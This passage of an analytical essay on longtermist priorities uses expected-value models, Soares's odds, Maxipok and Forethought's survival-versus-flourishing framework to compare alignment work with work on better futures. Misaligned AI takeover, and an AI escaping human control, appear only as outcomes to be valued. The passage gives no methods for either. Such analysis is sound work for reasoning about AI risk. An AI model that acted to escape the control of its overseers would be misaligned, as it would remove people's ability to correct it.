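| A | M | Gain | What a person would have to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | Aligned AGI brings a best feasible future and misaligned AGI brings nothing of value |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 | Aligned AGI brings a future that falls far short of the best |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | A misaligned AI's civilisation would be worth as much as ours |
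| 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.0015 | A misaligned AI would create somewhat more bad than good |

The Sufficiency premise sets A, and the Fragility premise sets M. Two people who agree completely about how hard alignment is and how worthless a misaligned AI's future would be can still disagree tenfold about what alignment work achieves, if one puts A at 1 and the other at 0.1. M matters more to the second person's estimate. Lowering it from 0 to −0.05 raises the gain by half if A is 0.1, but only by a twentieth if A is 1.

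Control and Permanence don't appear in the formula because both are assumed to be true. Suppose instead that the first AGI's values have only a 40% chance of settling the long-run future, and that if they don't, the two futures end up equally good. The gain is then 0.4 × d × (A − M). Necessity doesn't affect the gain, because it concerns a third value, that of a future without AGI.

### Soares's odds

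In a 2022 essay that called superintelligence necessary for an amazing future, Soares put rough numbers on several of these values. He sorted futures into seven grades and gave odds for each grade in four scenarios. In one, humans build a superintelligence and solve every problem involved in aiming it at what they would ideally want. In another, humans never develop advanced AI and never boost their own intelligence. In the third, aliens with their own superintelligence take over, and in the fourth, humans build a misaligned superintelligence.

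For unaided humans, his odds from the best grade downward are 1:5:7:5:14:1, with almost nothing for the worst grade. The parts add up to 33, so each represents a probability of about 3%. The last column of the table gives the estimates of a reader who disagreed with him about misaligned AI.

| Grade | Meaning | Unaided humans | Misaligned AI | Misaligned AI, reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
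| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the potential value | 3% | About 0 | About 0 |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations | 15% | About 0 | About 0 |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with the lives of fairly happy people of 2022 | 21% | About 0 | About 0 |
| Conscious but poor | No worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 15% | 10% | 10% |
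| Unconscious | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 42% | 90% | 60% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 3% | About 0 | 30% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

The column for unaided humans looks bleak mainly because Soares expects aliens or their AI to overpower them in 80% of cases. If we assume that aliens' misaligned AI would do no better than ours, his figures imply that a takeover by aliens who had solved their own alignment problem has about a 40% chance of being pretty good and about a 5% chance of being a weak dystopia. He expects such aliens to do far better than a misaligned AI.

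He ranks aligned superintelligence well above the other scenarios. One reader objected that this is nearly true by definition, since the scenario assumes that people have aimed the AI at what they would ideally want. Another thought that people might solve alignment but then deploy many aligned systems unwisely, with each user following short-sighted incentives "off a cliff". That reader roughly halved their estimate of the chance of a good outcome for this reason. If good outcomes are worth 1 and all others 0, this lowers A from nearly 1 to about 0.5.

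The grades rank futures without saying how much each is worth, so anyone who wants an expected value has to add those numbers. Suppose a conscious but poor future is worth 0.01 and an unconscious one 0. On Soares's odds, M is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, which is close enough to zero to ignore. If a weak dystopia is worth −0.2, the reader's odds give

0.1 × 0.01 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.059.

This raises the gain from an extra percentage point in the probability of alignment by only about 6% if A is 1, but by about 60% if A is 0.1. The effect could be much larger, because "weak dystopia" covers everything between an empty universe and the worst one physics allows. If a weak dystopia is worth −2 and A is 0.1, the gain would be seven times what Soares's odds imply. The reader's odds also make an AI takeover worse than a plague that leaves nothing behind, whereas Soares's odds make the two about equally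 bad.

The reader argued that developers often train AI towards something recognisably human that isn't what people value, such as predicting what humans will do, and that extreme optimisation of such a target could go badly wrong. Somebody replied that a conscious mind is complicated to build, and that of the arrangements of matter that bear some relation to human behaviour, far more are unconscious than conscious. This reply is based on the number of possible arrangements, but training doesn't choose among them at random, and both sets of odds are guesses.

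The same odds give a value for never building AGI. If a strong utopia is worth 1, a weak utopia 0.5 and a pretty good future 0.1, with the lower grades as before, unaided humans average about 0.12. Building AGI is then better than never building it if the chance of alignment is above about 12% on Soares's odds for misaligned AI, or 17% on the reader's, assuming that aligned AGI is worth 1. If aligned AGI is worth only 0.1, no chance of alignment is high enough. (Someone that pessimistic about aligned AGI would probably mark down unaided humans too.)

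### Maxipok and the two kinds of impact

Many people who care about the long-run future act as though A were close to 1. Bostrom gave them a rule called Maxipok, by which anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule ignores differences between OK outcomes.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay by MacAskill and Assadi, argues against the rule by splitting the effect of an action into two parts. Let x be the action and b a baseline in which the person simply wastes the time or money. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the person does x, and Kx is the expected value of the future if they do x and there is no catastrophe. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the action's expected value is PxKx and the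 baseline's is PbKb. Subtracting one from the other, and then adding and subtracting PxKb, gives

PxKx − PbKb = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. The first term matches the gain from alignment above when M is 0.

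The two can pull in opposite directions. Suppose terrorists will soon be able to make weapons that could kill everyone, with a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. If the future without the government is worth 1, the change in expected value is

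(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Under maxipok, the government is the right choice even though it lowers the expected value of the future by 4 percentage points. The example depends on the danger lasting only one century. If the 1% risk recurred every century, the chance of surviving six centuries without the government would be about 94%, and accepting a permanent 5% loss would be better.

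One critic of the essay pointed out that Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so a single case where it fails doesn't refute it. It should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. Another commenter thought Maxipok had a practical advantage, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. Both points are reasonable, but someone choosing between projects still needs to know when the rule is likely to mislead.

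### Do futures cluster at two values?

Maxipok would be a very good guide if Dichotomy were true. Forethought defines Dichotomy as the claim that, whatever anyone does, the difference our civilisation makes to the value of the universe clusters strongly around two values, one near zero and one very high. This is a more precise version of the view, reported in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that outcomes are all-or-nothing.

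Suppose every future without a catastrophe is worth between 0.98 and 1, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%. Improving those futures could gain at most 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.016, while removing the risk of catastrophe would gain almost 0.2. The best actions would then nearly always reduce existential risk. If futures without a catastrophe could be worth anything from 0.01 to 1, there would be no reason to expect this.

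One reason to believe in Dichotomy, suggested by Bostrom, is that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best course over time. Forethought compares this to a planet's gravity pulling in an object that comes close enough. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might similarly go on to achieve 90%.

The hope that abundance will make people more altruistic supports the same conclusion. Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. Each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while each unit of y adds the same amount. If the person switches to doing good after spending 1,000 units on themselves, someone with a million units will devote 99.9% of them to doing good. A very rich civilisation would then spend most of its resources on doing good even if its people's moral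 motives were weak. But their moral beliefs might still be wrong, and someone with a fortune might spend it on temples to a favoured god.

A commenter made a more careful version of this argument, in which people who want to do whatever is right, but aren't sure what that is, have reason to pool their evidence and should end up with similar beliefs, so their futures would be similar too. This may be true, but similar futures need not be good. If everybody converged on the same mistake, futures could cluster at a value of 0.1, and a small change in what people came to believe might be worth more than removing all the remaining risk of catastrophe.

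Dichotomy might also hold if value has a low ceiling, since most surviving civilisations would then come close to it. But if the ceiling is so low that the present world is already near it, preventing extinction would protect little additional value in the long run.

A bigger difficulty is that there may be no matching limit on how bad a future can be. Forethought imagines a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings in excruciating pain. Somebody could use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before this hell begins or make it ten times as large. If a hell ten times the size is ten times as bad, using the technology is right only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. Many people who think ten happy solar systems are hardly better than one would find this judgement plausible.

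If one happy solar system is already nearly as good as any future can be, and badness grows in proportion to resources, then filling all 10²² or so reachable star systems with suffering would be about 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of such a future would make human survival bad on average, so this view, which was supposed to support Maxipok, would recommend extinction.

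One commenter doubted that the future would contain many lives not worth living, because people could end their own lives. That seems too optimistic about digital minds, whose owners might not let them. A person can avoid the conclusion by putting a floor on value as well as a ceiling, but then has to accept that beyond some point more torture makes the future almost no worse.

The remaining argument for Dichotomy, which Forethought calls "extremity of the best", requires neither agreement nor a ceiling. Its premise is that the best way to use resources produces far more value per unit than nearly any other likely use. If we call whatever this best use produces "valorium", then a civilisation either makes valorium or wastes nearly everything. If pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium might be the computer that generates the most pleasure per joule of energy. Forethought makes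 the claim precise by asking whether the average value of the other likely uses that have positive value is less than a thousandth of the average value of the best likely uses.

The comparison has to be with things that future people or AIs are likely to make, so it isn't enough to observe that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless.

Some evidence suggests that experiences differ enormously in value. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described moments during his epilepsy as worth ten years of life. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next, though a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

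The perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Pleasure might work this way too, though there could still be huge differences between kinds of experience. Holding a newborn may be vastly better than eating ice cream, even if holding twins isn't twice as good as holding one baby.

Choices between gambles also count against a factor of a thousand. Suppose someone can choose between ten years guaranteed to be as good as the best experiences of their life and ten years with a 0.1% chance of being the best experience possible and a 99.9% chance of being neutral. If they prefer the guarantee, they are treating the best possible experience as less than 1,000 times as good as their own best. But people may be unable to imagine such an experience. Evolution also didn't select for human joy to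 be as intense as possible. An animal can lose everything in a minute by being killed but can't gain nearly as much in that time, which may be why extreme pain comes more easily to us than extreme joy. Designed minds might not have this limit.

Forethought is agnostic about extremity of the best, which seems right. It also argues that Dichotomy could fail even if that claim is true, because different groups may divide up the future's resources. If groups that make valorium control 30% of the galaxies and everyone else wastes theirs, the future is worth about 0.3 if we survive. With an 80% chance of survival, raising those groups' share by one percentage point adds 0.008 to the expected value, while raising the chance of survival by the same amount adds 0.003.

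A commenter replied that a very fine division could support Dichotomy instead. If 10,000 groups each have an independent 30% chance of using their territory well, the share used well will nearly always be between 28% and 32%, so surviving futures will be very similar. But Dichotomy also requires that nobody can change the share these futures cluster around. Anything that made every group slightly more likely to use its territory well, such as better education before space settlement, would change it.

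The other general objection is based on uncertainty. Someone might give a 50% chance to Dichotomy and a 50% chance to a view on which surviving futures are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their overall forecast then gives a good deal of probability to values between the extremes. An effort that would improve surviving futures by 0.1 if the second view is true, and achieve nothing if Dichotomy is true, is worth 0.05 on average.

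Dichotomy could still dominate the calculation if the best futures are far better when it is true than when it is false. But by the same reasoning, even more extreme views would dominate Dichotomy. Suppose a person gives a 10% chance to the view that the best uses of resources are 1,000 times as good as typical ones, a 1% chance to 100,000 times, and a 0.1% chance to ten million times. These views contribute 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to the average. Unless confidence falls as fast as the claimed advantage rises, the most extreme view will always dominate. This is a good reason to distrust this argument for letting Dichotomy dominate.

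*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, a short essay, rejects the two peaks on more practical grounds. It predicts that the future will be a compromise among many parties, much as the present is. AI may become powerful gradually, with weaker systems making the world more resilient before anyone builds one that could permanently take over. AI may also be superhuman at mathematics and science without being superhuman at everything, and people may find it easier to trade with than many expect. The essay says alignment is fairly likely to be easy, but doubts that humanity will pursue anything as ambitious as coherent extrapolated volition. Most of these points are objections to Control. Only the last describes a world where aligned AGI is in charge and the value of the future still falls between the two peaks.

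The same critic who defended Maxipok as a rule of thumb also proposed a weaker Dichotomy, on which most lock-ins that would predictably move civilisation away from the best outcomes might leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. Those lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes. A permanent dictatorship, for example, might waste nearly all of that value, so preventing it would follow from Maxipok. The critic accepts exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

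This version is much easier to believe, especially for anyone who thinks that a single serious mistake could ruin the future. But it broadens existential catastrophe far beyond extinction and AI takeover. A bad law about digital minds or a careless rule for dividing up space could count, so someone who followed Maxipok on this understanding would do much of what its opponents recommend.

### Surviving and flourishing

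Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) estimates how much is at stake in each kind of work. Let S, for Surviving, be the probability that nothing locks in a future of almost no value this century. Let F, for Flourishing, be the expected value of the future if civilisation avoids that fate both this century and later. The expected value of the future is roughly proportional to S × F. The model leaves out the chance of surviving later centuries because it would multiply both sides of any comparison equally.

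MacAskill gives 0.8 for S and 0.1 for F as illustrative figures close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Perfect survival would raise this to 1 × 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Perfect flourishing would raise it to 0.8 × 1, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would add as much value as removing every risk to survival.

| S | F | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
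|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |

Flourishing has more room for improvement whenever F is lower than S. MacAskill acknowledges in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), a post introducing these ideas, that the argument fails for people who think doom is very likely. The table shows how likely it has to be. Someone who expects a 50% chance of catastrophe and puts F at 0.1 should still find nine times as much at stake in flourishing as in survival, but someone who puts those figures at 90% and 0.5 should care mostly about survival.

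The post cites forecasts of 1% and 4% for human extinction this century, but S also excludes any locked-in future worth less than 0.001, even if everyone in it is alive and happy. On a linear view, a happy civilisation that could never leave the solar system falls far below that threshold. Anyone who takes F from a linear view therefore can't take S from a forecast of extinction.

The comparison between S and F can change completely depending on which outcomes count as catastrophes. Suppose there is an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and AI takeover, and the future then has a 10% chance of being worth 1 and a 90% chance of being worth 0. If only extinction and takeover count as catastrophes, S is 0.8 and F is 0.1. If every worthless future counts, S is 0.08 and F is 1, so only raising S can increase the expected value. The expected value is 0.08 either way. The comparison is therefore little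 help in deciding what to do until people specify which disasters lower S and which lower F.

Forethought adds that the worlds people save from catastrophe may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 0.19, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 0.01. The average future is worth 0.10. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance (0.38 ÷ 0.40) that the world is badly run. The future they save is therefore worth only 0.019 on average, about a fifth of the 0.10 average.

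This discount applies if their work removes the same share of the risk in both worlds. If it instead cuts the risk by one percentage point in each, the average future saved is worth 0.10 and there is no discount. Commenters on the post also questioned whether dangerous worlds are bad in other ways. Competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous, but it has often made people richer and freer too. Much of the risk may also depend on how hard alignment is, which has little to do with how well people run the world. MacAskill answered that a well-run world would probably have already removed an avoidable risk without that person's help.

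The possibility of aliens changes how preventing extinction compares with aligning AGI. Suppose human civilisation would achieve a value of 0.1, and that without it, aliens would eventually use half of the same resources equally well. Human expansion then reduces what the aliens achieve by 0.05, so humanity's net contribution is 0.05. A paperclip maximiser that expanded just as far would cause the same reduction while producing nothing of value, so its net contribution is −0.05. The difference between aligned and misaligned AGI is still 0.1, but preventing extinction is worth half as much as it would be without aliens.

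The strongest objection to focusing on flourishing is that nobody knows how to improve it much. The gain of 0.72 comes from making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one, which is far beyond anyone's power. A project that removes 1% of the risk to survival gains 0.002 × 0.1, or 0.0002, while one that closes 1% of the gap in flourishing gains 0.8 × 0.009, or 0.0072. But if the same effort closes only a fiftieth as much of the flourishing gap, the gain falls to about 0.00014 and the survival project is better.

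Flourishing may be harder to influence than survival, for several reasons. Most people strongly want to stay alive, so warnings about extinction can appeal to a desire they already have. Using official American figures for the value of a life, Forethought calculates that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of everyone in the country dying. Few people care as much about how somebody uses another galaxy in a million years. A single company or government can fund alignment research or stockpile protective equipment, but rules for digital minds or for space may need international agreement. Some of these questions will also arise only after AI becomes very capable, when today's work may be irrelevant and AI systems could do far more of the work themselves. If AGI arrives within about three years, a new field may not have time to achieve anything.

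Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two differences roughly cancel out. It notes that AI safety looked hopeless a decade ago and became tractable after years of effort. It also argues that tractability rarely differs by more than a factor of about 100 between problems that people can make any progress on, but a factor of 100 is enough to reverse a ratio of 36.

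Some work could improve both the aligned and the misaligned future. Forethought suggests choosing the values that developers try to give an AI so that it would still produce a good future if it escaped human control. Suppose the whole 20% chance of not surviving in MacAskill's example comes from misaligned AI. Raising the value of that outcome from 0 to 0.1 would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected value, as much as guaranteeing survival would. Researchers can start on a small version of this problem now by studying which values to give current systems, though they don't yet know whether those values would last in an AI powerful enough to take over.
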